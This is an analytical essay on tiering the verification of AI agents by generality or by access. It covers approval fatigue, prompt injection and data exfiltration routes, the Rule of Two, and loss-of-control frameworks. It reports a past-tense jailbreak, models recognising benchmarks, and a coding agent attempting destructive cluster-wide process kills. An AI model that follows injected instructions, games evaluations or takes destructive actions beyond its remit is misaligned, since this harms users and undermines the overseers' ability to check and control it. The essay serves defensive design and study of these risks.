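# Should the verification of AI agents scale with their generality or with their permissions and affordances?

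## What agent verification is and what its tiers are for

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools to carry out a task. Nearly all current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more text. On its own, the model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools (a mail client, a web browser, a command line) and giving it accounts, meaning the logins and keys it needs for other systems to accept its requests. The agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a tool call, and the surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

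Definitions of an agent differ slightly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as any system that connects a language model to ordinary software in order to call and run external tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, adds memory, outside data sources and the agent's privileges. Both definitions include more than the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that the same model can produce very different agents depending on the environment and tools that developers build around it. Passing tests in one product therefore doesn't show that a model would pass them in another.

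Agent verification covers every check that an agent behaves acceptably, both before and after it is deployed. Engineers first test the agent in a sealed-off copy of its environment, where specialists attack it to find weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise repeating such tests with different tools and different degrees of independence, because both can change the results. They also warn that models may behave differently during an evaluation. In a configuration review, someone checks whether the agent's task needs each of its accounts and access rights. This review has to be repeated, as the agencies show with a hypothetical purchasing agent whose owners review its rights only at launch. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments.

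Identity checks establish which agent is making a request and for whom. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want systems to tell agents from people and to link each action to the person who delegated it. Approval requires the agent to stop while a person allows or refuses a single action, and monitoring involves people or other programs watching the agent's actions and logs for signs of trouble.

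Computer scientists also use the word much more narrowly, to mean formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification on every input it could receive. Such a proof needs an exact specification, and nobody has one for "handles the mail sensibly". The software around the model is a better candidate, especially the gate that allows or blocks tool calls. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, 11 state their rules in some formal way, but none comes with a proof that the code enforcing those rules is correct. They think the proof is worth attempting because this code is a small part of any agent. It would still show only that the gate follows its rules, which could permit a bad email.

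### Why the checks come in tiers

Verification takes time and money, because testing occupies skilled people and every approval halts work until somebody answers. An organisation with hundreds of agents cannot run every check on each one, so it sorts them into tiers, classes of agents that must pass the same set of checks. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* applies the same reasoning to single actions. It warns that uniform oversight either greatly slows routine work or misses a high-consequence decision. It recommends letting low-risk, reversible actions run by themselves, notifying an operator of medium-risk ones, and holding anything high-risk or irreversible until a person approves it. Sorting whole agents into tiers is an earlier step that determines how much testing, review and monitoring each agent gets.

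Verification is limited by human attention as well as money. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users trying to get their own work done while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. After enough prompts, they stop looking closely at what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. The problem predates agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they install an app. It also describes a difficulty specific to agents, which is that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it.

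Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so this rate proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in which one prompt per session displayed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting an automated reviewer to replace these prompts, and the testers were working on a mock project with nothing of their own to lose, so developers guarding real code may well do better. Low stakes are a less likely explanation for the decline, because they were just as low at the start of a session as at the end.

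Evidence from outside the vendors is milder but supports the same conclusion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately approved about 40% of those seven. Another group could write standing rules in advance but mostly chose "ask me each time" (114 of 140 rules). In that group, about 60% of the overreaching actions went through, nearly all with the participant's approval.

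Outside the laboratory, some people stop using approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user's setup approved actions automatically. In others, the user approved a command, but the prompt did not show how it would affect their files.

This weakens the case for relaxing the checks on an agent because people have approved its actions a thousand times in a row. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. It also gives tiers a purpose beyond saving money on low-risk agents. Each needless approval of a harmless agent's action makes the same person's next approval a little less reliable, and that approval may concern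 an agent that can empty a database.

### Chance and damage

Sorting agents by risk requires some idea of what risk is made of. The usual split is between how likely something is to go wrong and how bad it is if it does. Booth and colleagues name both, as likelihood of compromise and impact, and the Australian Signals Directorate adds reversibility, which belongs on the damage side: a backup restores a deleted file, but nobody can recall an email once a stranger has read it. For a single kind of failure,

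expected harm = chance of the failure × damage if it happens,

and for an agent that can fail in several ways one adds up the products.

A good tiering measure has to account for both the chance that an agent fails and the damage a failure would do. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given month, and the failure costs $200 to put right. Another has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and its failure costs $1 million. The expected monthly losses are $20 and $1,000. A measure based only on the chance of failure would give priority to the first agent, even though its expected loss is fifty times smaller. A measure based only on damage would overrate an agent that could do something terrible but almost never will. The measure therefore has to predict the product of chance and damage, using facts available before the agent has failed at anything. Even the product is a simplification, because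 a firm that a single $1 million loss would bankrupt has good reason to give damage more weight.

Prompt injection is the failure that most clearly involves both factors. The attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an incoming email, so that the agent follows them. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, the attacker similarly enters a command where a program expects data, but programmers can prevent this because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. Language models have no such fix, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model receives the developer's instructions and outside material as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, with no enforced boundary between them. A job applicant may therefore get a favourable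 score by hiding a request for one in a CV. Training and filters make such attacks harder, but David C thinks they may never be fully preventable, and that designers should assume an attacker can do whatever the agent's tools can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) divides the attack into a source, which is a way to get text in front of the model, and a sink, which is an ability that is dangerous if an attacker can use it. The attacker needs both. Roughly, sources affect the chance of harm and sinks affect the damage.

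The traditional way of limiting the damage is least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the access the task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from accidents and errors. They also gave a reason that bears directly on verification, which is that when someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit. The rule is fairly easy to state for conventional software, since the programmer knows which files the program will open. It is harder to state for agents, and Booth and colleagues ask, without answering, how anyone can set the least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are not fully predictable at deployment. In practice organisations often grant too much access. The Australian Signals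 Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

### Four agents and two proposals

Four illustrative agents make the choice between tiering measures concrete.

Agent A is an inbox assistant that runs on a small, cheap model and handles only mail. It can read every message in its owner's account and send new ones. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance uses a similar agent, an email assistant with write access to any inbox, as a standard example of overly broad permission.

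Agent B browses the web while logged in to its user's accounts, so its activity appears to a site as part of the user's own session. When Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents in May and June 2026, they found that ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions for that browser. Agent mode opened Gmail without asking for permission, which ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed.

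Agent C is a frontier model in a chat window with no tools. Strictly speaking, it is not an agent, but it belongs in the comparison as the limiting case, a system with very broad ability that affects the world only through the people who read its answers.

Agent D is a frontier coding agent with production credentials, which give it access to the live systems a company and its customers depend on. As an example of what such an agent can attempt, Anthropic reports that during a long internal session, its coding agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

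One proposal is to scale verification with an agent's generality, the breadth of tasks and domains in which it works effectively, and with the capability that usually accompanies it, on the grounds that a general agent will meet situations its testers never imagined. Much of the support for this view comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who hold that general-purpose agents may behave unexpectedly in contexts nobody anticipated and that verification gets harder as an agent's goals become more complex. But they would not base tiers on generality alone, since they also link risk to what an agent can affect.

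The rival proposal is to scale verification with permissions and affordances, which are roughly what the agent is allowed to do and what its environment makes possible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that the privileges an organisation assigns to agents "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

| Agent | Tier by generality | Tier by access |
|---|---|---|
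| A: inbox assistant | Low | High |
| B: logged-in browsing agent | Middle to high | High |
| C: frontier model without tools | High | Low |
| D: frontier coding agent with production credentials | High | High |

D gets the strictest checks under both proposals, so it cannot help anyone choose between them, and B helps only a little. A and C swap places in the ranking from one proposal to the other. Two systems can easily match on one measure and differ on the other. In their profiles, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave the chat-only ChatGPT-3.5 and the tool-using Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same grade for generality, although only Claude could act on other systems directly.

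Anyone who knows the owner's address can put text in front of A's model, and A's ability to send mail gives an attacker a way to get information out. If somebody manipulates C, the immediate result is a bad answer, which has no effect until a person acts on it. But that person may be the one who wants to do harm, and a frontier model can help them far more than a mail sorter can. An organisation able to test only one system would test C under the generality proposal and A under the access proposal.

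## Generality and the argument for tiering by it

People often call the agents that seem to need the strictest checks "sophisticated", a word that mixes several properties, as do definitions of agents. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 papers and found that one of the two main approaches defines agentic AI by its ability to complete a complex task independently. This definition combines how well the system performs, how hard its task is and how little help it gets, and each can change without the others.

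Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents by four separate properties, each with its own scale. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. It runs from A.0, for a system that can only do what someone dictates, to A.5, for one that performs every task without oversight. Goal complexity starts at GC.0, for a system with no goal. An agent at GC.1 pursues one goal fairly directly, one at GC.4 has to balance and order many subgoals, and one at GC.5 can also generate its own goals. Efficacy, an agent's effect on its surroundings, matters mainly to the rival proposal. Generality, the last property, has six grades.

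| Grade | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human cognitive work |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task |

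Capability is not one of the four, although the grades assume some of it, since an agent has to do a task well for the task to count. Morris and colleagues (2024), whose work Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build on, rate breadth and performance separately. They class the Go program AlphaGo as a "virtuoso" narrow system, one that performs at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults at Go. They put the chatbots of the time at the lowest grade of general AI, roughly equal to an unskilled person across many tasks. An agent can therefore be very capable without being general, or general without being very capable.

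Autonomy also varies independently of capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent whose model, tools, computer and task stay fixed while only the user's role changes, from directing the agent's steps to observing. Commercial products already offer such a range. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents 30 widely used agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that a single product can offer both an ordinary chat that waits for the user after each turn and a "deep research" mode that works largely alone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes one scale for what an agent is technically able to do and another for the autonomy an organisation allows it. The capability grade informs the allowed autonomy but does not determine it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

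Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply their scales to four real systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

The two language models tie at G.3 despite Claude's tools. Waymo's car only drives, so it is less general than either, but it has the largest effect on the world of the four because a driving mistake can injure someone. If generality alone set the tiers, the car would get fewer checks than a chatbot from 2022. The scale is also coarse. Most current language models would probably be graded G.3 or G.4, so the grades help little in deciding which of two language-model agents to check first.

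### The generality of the model and the breadth of the task

Agent A, the inbox assistant, only handles mail, so its task puts it at about G.2. But it runs on a language model, and even a small language model can translate, write code and answer questions about history, which puts A's model at G.3 or higher. Tiering by generality therefore gives different results for A depending on whether the grade is based on the model or the deployed task.

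This problem affects much more than inbox assistants. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They included only general-purpose products, so their count is weak evidence about narrow agents. But some of those products are tools for building narrow agents. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets a business create an agent by filling in the fields of a prepared prompt, and the underlying model comes from OpenAI. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue that a general-purpose model remains general-purpose even after developers tune it for a single prediction task, because it still relies on the broad internal representation it learned earlier.

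If the model's generality sets the tier, most of an organisation's agents end up in the same one, which doesn't help it decide where to spend its testing budget. The breadth of the task separates agents better, but only if agents stay within their tasks. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do in *OffTopicEval*. They gave the models written instructions for 21 narrow roles, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and then asked questions that the instructions told the models to refuse. Some were plainly off-topic exam questions, and others were the same questions reworded to look as if they belonged to the role.

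The results varied widely between models. Llama-3.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), refused 70% of the plain off-topic questions but only 4% of the disguised ones. The largest Qwen-3 model refused 99% of the plain questions and 29% of the disguised ones. Among the leading closed models, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95% of both kinds and Gemini 2.5 Pro over 99% of both, while GPT-5 refused 98% and 63%. The cheaper closed models did worse, with Claude 3.5 Haiku refusing only 8% of the plain questions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer cheap ones may well do better. Still, an organisation that puts an agent in a low tier because its task is narrow should first check that the model keeps to the task, particularly if the agent, like A, runs on a small model.

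The agents in Lei and colleagues' test only answered questions, so most of their lapses would have done little harm. For an agent that acts, lacking the tools for other tasks is a better guarantee of narrowness. An inbox assistant with no access to a payment system cannot pay an invoice, however broad its model is. But withholding a tool restricts access, so to the extent that a task is reliably narrow, a tier based on task breadth already depends partly on what the agent can reach, which the rival proposal measures directly.

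### Four premises

The case for stricter checks on more general agents rests on four premises:

1. A general agent meets more situations than anyone can test.
2. It pursues complex goals, which make its behaviour harder to judge.
3. A single flaw in it spreads across many domains and customers.
4. A capable agent may obtain access that nobody gave it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel supply material for all four, but they mention the worry about access only in a footnote and do not combine them into an argument for tiers.

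The premise about testing starts from the idea that narrow systems are easy to check, for which Wang and colleagues give three reasons. A narrow system's task is defined, so evaluators know what to measure. Its inputs are bounded, so a test can cover them. And other evaluators can repeat the test and get the same result. Suppose testers draw 300 cases at random from the work a narrow system will actually do, and it handles all of them properly. If it failed in 1% of cases or more, the chance of this result would be less than 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

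That inference depends on the 300 cases being a fair sample of later use. Nobody can draw such a sample for a system whose users may ask it for anything. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, adds that results for narrow AI carried over between settings because the task stayed the same, whereas the tasks of general-purpose AI vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the diversity of uses makes it very difficult to design tests for every way a system could fail. It gives the example of researchers who got around a model's safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

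This premise is sound, but it concerns the variety of an agent's inputs, which can be large even when its task is narrow. Agent A only handles mail, yet any stranger can send it any text. The testers picked their 300 cases at random, whereas an attacker will look for a message that works. The narrow task does make wrong actions easier to recognise. For example, testers can easily tell that an inbox assistant shouldn't forward the whole mailbox to an unknown address. The premise therefore supports more testing for any agent that reads outside material, but gives only a weaker reason to treat A differently from a broader agent.

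An agent's behaviour is harder to judge when its goals are more complex. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a document summariser, which evaluators can check against summaries written by people, with agents that plan over long periods or trade one value against another. People may be unable to tell whether such agents have made a good decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they cannot easily evaluate alone, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current interpretability techniques depend on major simplifying assumptions, so evaluators cannot yet rely on them heavily.

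Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide measurements that bear on this. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs in the same form each time it attempts a task, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent pattern. They ran models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions and software repairs, usually at least 30 times per question. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer and took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts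 were still more incoherent, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

Incoherent errors make an agent harder to check. If an agent fails a certain task every time, one test reveals the problem. If it fails one attempt in ten, it has a 90% chance of passing one test and about a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. Verifying long tasks therefore requires many repetitions, which cost money.

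The study supports tiering by generality less than it may seem to. Error-incoherence is a share of the error, not a measure of its size. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions became more consistent. Errors tended to become less consistent with size only on the hardest questions, and Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. More importantly, they varied task length, task difficulty and model size, while the premise requires a link between incoherence and breadth. A coding agent that works for hours in one codebase has long, difficult tasks and a narrow remit. Waymo's car combines a goal complexity of GC.4 with a generality of only G.2. The premise therefore supports extra checking for agents with long or complex tasks, however many kinds of task they do.

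Generality affects how widely a flaw can cause damage, as well as how hard the flaw is to find. A specialised agent may do serious harm in its own field, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think it unlikely to cause trouble across several sectors at once. General models serve many sectors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in a widely used model can reach every application that depends on it, in fields from healthcare to finance.

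Switching to another company's model may not avoid the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The random baseline probably exaggerates the effect, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any measure of excessive agreement depends on what one assumes independent models would do. Shared errors on exam questions also don't prove that models share security weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial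 Robustness* (2026) raises that possibility for distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's outputs and may inherit its exploitable defects unnoticed. A cheap model such as A's could be made this way.

For an organisation with many agents, a shared flaw changes the worst case more than the average. If 20 agents each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and each failure causes $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is $10,000 a month whether or not the failures are connected. The chance of all 20 failing together is practically zero if the failures are independent, but if they all stem from one flaw in a shared model, there is a 1% chance each month of losing $1 million at once.

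That is a good reason to test a widely used model very thoroughly, but it doesn't help rank the agents built on it, because the inbox assistant and the coding agent both have the flaw. It makes sense to test the model once, on behalf of everyone who uses it, and then sort the agents by something else. Tests of the model also cannot replace tests of the agents. Staufer and colleagues found safety documentation specific to the agent, rather than its underlying model, for only four of the 30 products they examined.

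The premise about access is the most direct challenge to the rival proposal. If an agent can obtain access it was not given, a list of its permissions understates what it can do, and a tier based on that list will be too low. But the worry comes from particular skills, such as finding a forgotten password or a weakness in a program, which a narrow agent specialising in computer security could have and a broad but mediocre assistant might lack. Ability alone also doesn't determine how an agent behaves. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether security agents stay within authorised limits, found significant differences between models of nearly equal capability. So this premise supports checking an agent's specific skills and how it tends to use them, and a grade for breadth cannot replace those checks.

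### Hard to check or dangerous

An obvious objection is that the premises about untestable situations and complex goals concern how hard an agent is to check, not how much harm it could do. An agent that drafts internal memos on any subject is difficult to test thoroughly, but a bad memo usually does little harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts such an agent in a different risk tier from one that makes irreversible payments to outsiders with little review, even if both use the same model. It would set tiers by how many steps an agent takes between human checks, whether its actions can be undone, and how much it can reach when it fails, and does not include generality as a criterion.

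Wang and colleagues make a similar objection to laws aimed at general-purpose models. One model may help to screen job applicants and also write children's stories, and these uses have little in common except technical properties such as the model's size. Rules based on those properties are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", so they recommend regulating uses and consequences instead. They would allow rules based on technical properties as a last resort, where rules about uses are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. The same reasoning applies to an organisation's tiers, though they are not laws, because a tier based on the model doesn't reflect the differences between uses that determine most of the damage.

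Defenders of tiering by generality reasonably reply that being hard to check makes an agent riskier, because tests find fewer of its faults and more remain when it goes into use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a gap between test results and real behaviour. In one study it cites, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) adds that models trained on much of the internet may recognise a benchmark, either from their training data or by inference, which makes a good score less informative.

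Splitting the chance of failure in the earlier formula for expected harm shows how far the reply goes:

expected harm = chance of a serious fault × share of faults the checks miss × damage.

Suppose that a narrow and a general agent each have a 10% chance of containing a serious fault, and that every missed fault eventually causes its damage. The checks miss 10% of such faults in the narrow agent and 50% in the general one, so the chance of a missed fault is 1% for the narrow agent and 5% for the general one. If both could do the same damage, the general agent would be five times as risky. But if the narrow agent makes payments and could lose $100,000, while the general one writes memos and could cost $1,000, the expected loss is $1,000 for the narrow agent and $50 for the general one.

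The effect of poor checking is also limited, because checks can't miss more than all of the faults. If they miss 10% of the faults in the narrow agent, they can miss at most ten times that share in the general agent. Damage has no comparable limit, and an emptied bank account can easily be a thousand times worse than a bad memo. The size of the checking effect is unknown, since neither the safety report nor the paper on strategic behaviour compares how many faults testers miss in narrow and general agents. General agents might also start with more faults than narrow ones, or with fewer if their models are better.

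The reply also creates a problem for its defenders, because if testing misses half of an agent's faults, more testing of the same kind may not find many of the rest. Least privilege limits the damage even from undiscovered faults. Generality is most useful for ranking agents with the same access. Suppose two coding agents hold identical credentials for a company's live systems, but one only updates outdated software packages while the other takes any request from any engineer. The second agent will meet far more untested situations, with the same power to do damage in each, so it should get the stricter checks.

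## Permissions, affordances and the argument for tiering by them

To judge whether two agents have the same access, a reviewer needs to know what counts as access. Most of the vocabulary comes from two reports by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. One of them, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, defines a system's available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that it has. Examples include an internet connection and a tool for running code. The report also includes how widely a system is distributed, since a system that millions of people use has more opportunities to affect the world than one in a laboratory.

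They use affordances to distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do with whatever affordances it needed. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances it could obtain from its present position. For a model that knows how to browse the web but has no connection, browsing is only an absolute capability. For a model that can browse but cannot add two six-digit numbers itself, adding them is a reachable capability, because it can find an online calculator.

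Connecting a model to a new tool doesn't change its absolute capabilities, but it expands what the model can do in its current setting and what it can reach from there. Tiering by capability ranks agents on their absolute capabilities, while tiering by access ranks them on what they can do or reach from their current setting. Sharkey and colleagues want auditing to increase with both absolute capabilities and affordances, and they want an audit before anyone expands a system's affordances.

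Apollo's Loss of Control Playbook (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) keeps this definition of affordances and adds permissions, which are a system's authorisations "to exercise its capabilities through the available affordances". In its example, an agent may have the technical means to reach a social media site and read posts, but no permission to publish any. Another agent may have permission to publish but no connection to the site, so it cannot use that permission until someone connects it. An administrator can therefore restrict an agent by withholding the connection or by limiting what the agent may do with it.

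A tier based on access should count only restrictions that are enforced outside the model. If only a sentence in its instructions stops an agent from publishing, the agent still has the means to publish, and an attacker who hijacks it can tell it to ignore the sentence. If the site itself rejects posts from the agent's account, an attacker who hijacks the agent still can't publish from that account.

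*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses these words differently. In it, a "capability" is an action such as running code or altering an agent's permissions, and the "affordances" are the system's components and design. The framework calls for stricter controls on systems with more capabilities, which is closer to tiering by access than to the generality proposal, despite the wording.

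### Apollo's reason for setting capabilities aside

The playbook deals with loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues apply the term only to severe events. If a coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions, they call it a "deviation".

Besides affordances and permissions, their framework includes the deployment context, meaning what a system is for and where it operates. An AI system that transliterates archived documents for an army works in the same environment as one used for targeting, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. In such contexts, a malfunction would do severe damage and would be likely to spread because of complexity or lack of time, though it need not be any more likely to occur than elsewhere.

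A reviewer who follows the framework first decides whether the context is high-stakes. For each affordance, the reviewer then asks whether the task needs it, works out every action it would make possible, and uses permissions to block as many of the dangerous actions as the task allows. Reviewers should repeat this review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

Stix and colleagues leave out capabilities for a practical reason. They concede that a framework built on capabilities and propensities (what a system can do and what it tends to do) would be "intuitive and ideal". But researchers do not agree on which capabilities a system would need to escape control, such as whether it would have to be able to copy itself, or on what those capabilities consist of. They also disagree on thresholds. At the time of the playbook, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to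 automate an entry-level remote researcher's work, while Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress. There is also no accepted way to add up several capabilities that each fall short of a threshold.

This shows that access is easier to assess than capability, but not that it predicts harm better, and Stix and colleagues call their approach complementary to work on capabilities. For the ordinary damage that most organisations worry about, a stronger reason to look at access is that agents differ in it much more than in skill. Practically any current language model can write an email or a command that deletes a file, but not every agent has a mailbox to send from or files it can delete.

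### A published scale for effects on the world

The scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use for efficacy, an agent's effect on its surroundings, comes close to grading access. An AI adviser that only recommends trades has much less efficacy than one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. The grade depends on how much the agent can change and on the kind of environment in which it acts:

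| Grade | Which agents receive it |
|---|---|
| E.0 | Any agent that can only observe, whatever its environment |
| E.1 | Constrained impact in a simulated environment |
| E.2 | Constrained impact in a mediated environment, or intermediate impact in a simulated one |
| E.3 | Constrained impact in a physical environment, intermediate impact in a mediated one, or comprehensive impact in a simulated one |
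| E.4 | Intermediate impact in a physical environment, or comprehensive impact in a mediated one |
| E.5 | Comprehensive impact in a physical environment |

Constrained impact is local and usually temporary, intermediate impact is substantial and lasting, and comprehensive impact approaches full control. In a simulated environment, a reset can often undo what the agent does. In a mediated one, the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical one, it handles objects directly. An agent with little power over physical objects gets the same grade, E.3, as one with considerable influence through people.

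Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the scale combines an agent's capability with its environment. An agent's impact depends partly on how well it can control outcomes, so a skilled agent and a clumsy one could receive different grades even with the same permissions. This makes sense for estimating what an agent will accomplish, but an organisation cannot determine the grade from a list of permissions alone.

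Agent A, the inbox assistant, also fits the three kinds of environment badly, as do most software agents. It sends mail without a person mediating, but a mailbox is hardly a physical object. The levels of impact measure change, so they miss the leak when an agent copies a mailbox to a stranger and leaves the original unchanged. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grades as rough guidance, to which others might add speed, scale or reversibility.

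Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, suggest simpler weights that ignore the agent's skill: 1 for permission to read something, 3 to write to it, and 9 to change its settings or decide who may use it. Even reading private data gets a weight of 1. They leave secrecy out of the weights because the danger of reading a secret depends on what else the agent can do.

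### Why combinations matter more than numbers

An agent with three permissions can be much more dangerous than one with twenty that only let it read public price lists, since the second has nothing secret to leak. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. Together they give an attacker something to steal, a way to instruct the agent, and a route for getting the data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

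The route out is easy to overlook because an agent doesn't need a mail account to leak data. It can put the data into the web address of an image it loads or of a link it offers the user. A single tool can supply all three ingredients. Willison describes one that connected agents to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. It let an agent read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish what it found in a proposed code change. The tool used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software through programs called MCP servers. Willison worries that the standard encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers. One supplier's tool may provide access to private data and another's the route out, and neither supplier can fix the combination.

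The trifecta covers only data theft, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to agents that an attacker could use to delete files or make payments. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in one session: it can process untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. A session ends when the agent restarts with an empty context. If a task requires all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the inclusion of an agent's ability to change things, since attackers can do worse things than steal data.

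Agents A and B both have all three properties.

| Property | A: inbox assistant | B: logged-in browsing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Any email that arrives | Any page it opens |
| Sensitive access | The owner's whole mailbox | Every account it is logged in to |
| Change or outside communication | Sends new messages | Submits forms, posts, opens web addresses |

Meta works through a hypothetical email bot almost identical to A. Its developer could let it process only mail from trusted senders, let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, or run it without any sensitive data. The last option is fine for a test environment but defeats the purpose of an inbox assistant.

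B is harder to fix because its purpose depends on stored logins, whereas Meta's example of a web research assistant runs in an isolated browser without any. B's developer could adopt the controls of Meta's travel assistant, which asks a person to confirm every booking or payment and never visits a web address it has composed itself. The confirmation step relies on people reading what they confirm, and Meta warns that a user may approve a warning blindly.

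Parkinson and colleagues turn the Rule of Two into a formula. In their proposal, an agent pays for extra permissions out of a limited budget, and the price includes a multiplier:

multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination already held).

The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of Meta's three properties and 3 for an agent with two. With all three it would be infinite, so the system refuses the request. The same permission can therefore carry a low multiplier for one agent and be refused to another, depending on what else each agent holds.

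Parkinson and colleagues also count properties that the agent has given up. If an agent reads a private file and then loses access to it, the contents are still in the text that the model reads, so the agent can still leak them. Meta is more lenient and would let an agent browse the internet and then open internal systems in the same session, provided that it loses outside communication in between. Parkinson and colleagues would refuse the switch, which is safer but blocks some useful work. They have not yet tested how well their scheme works in practice.

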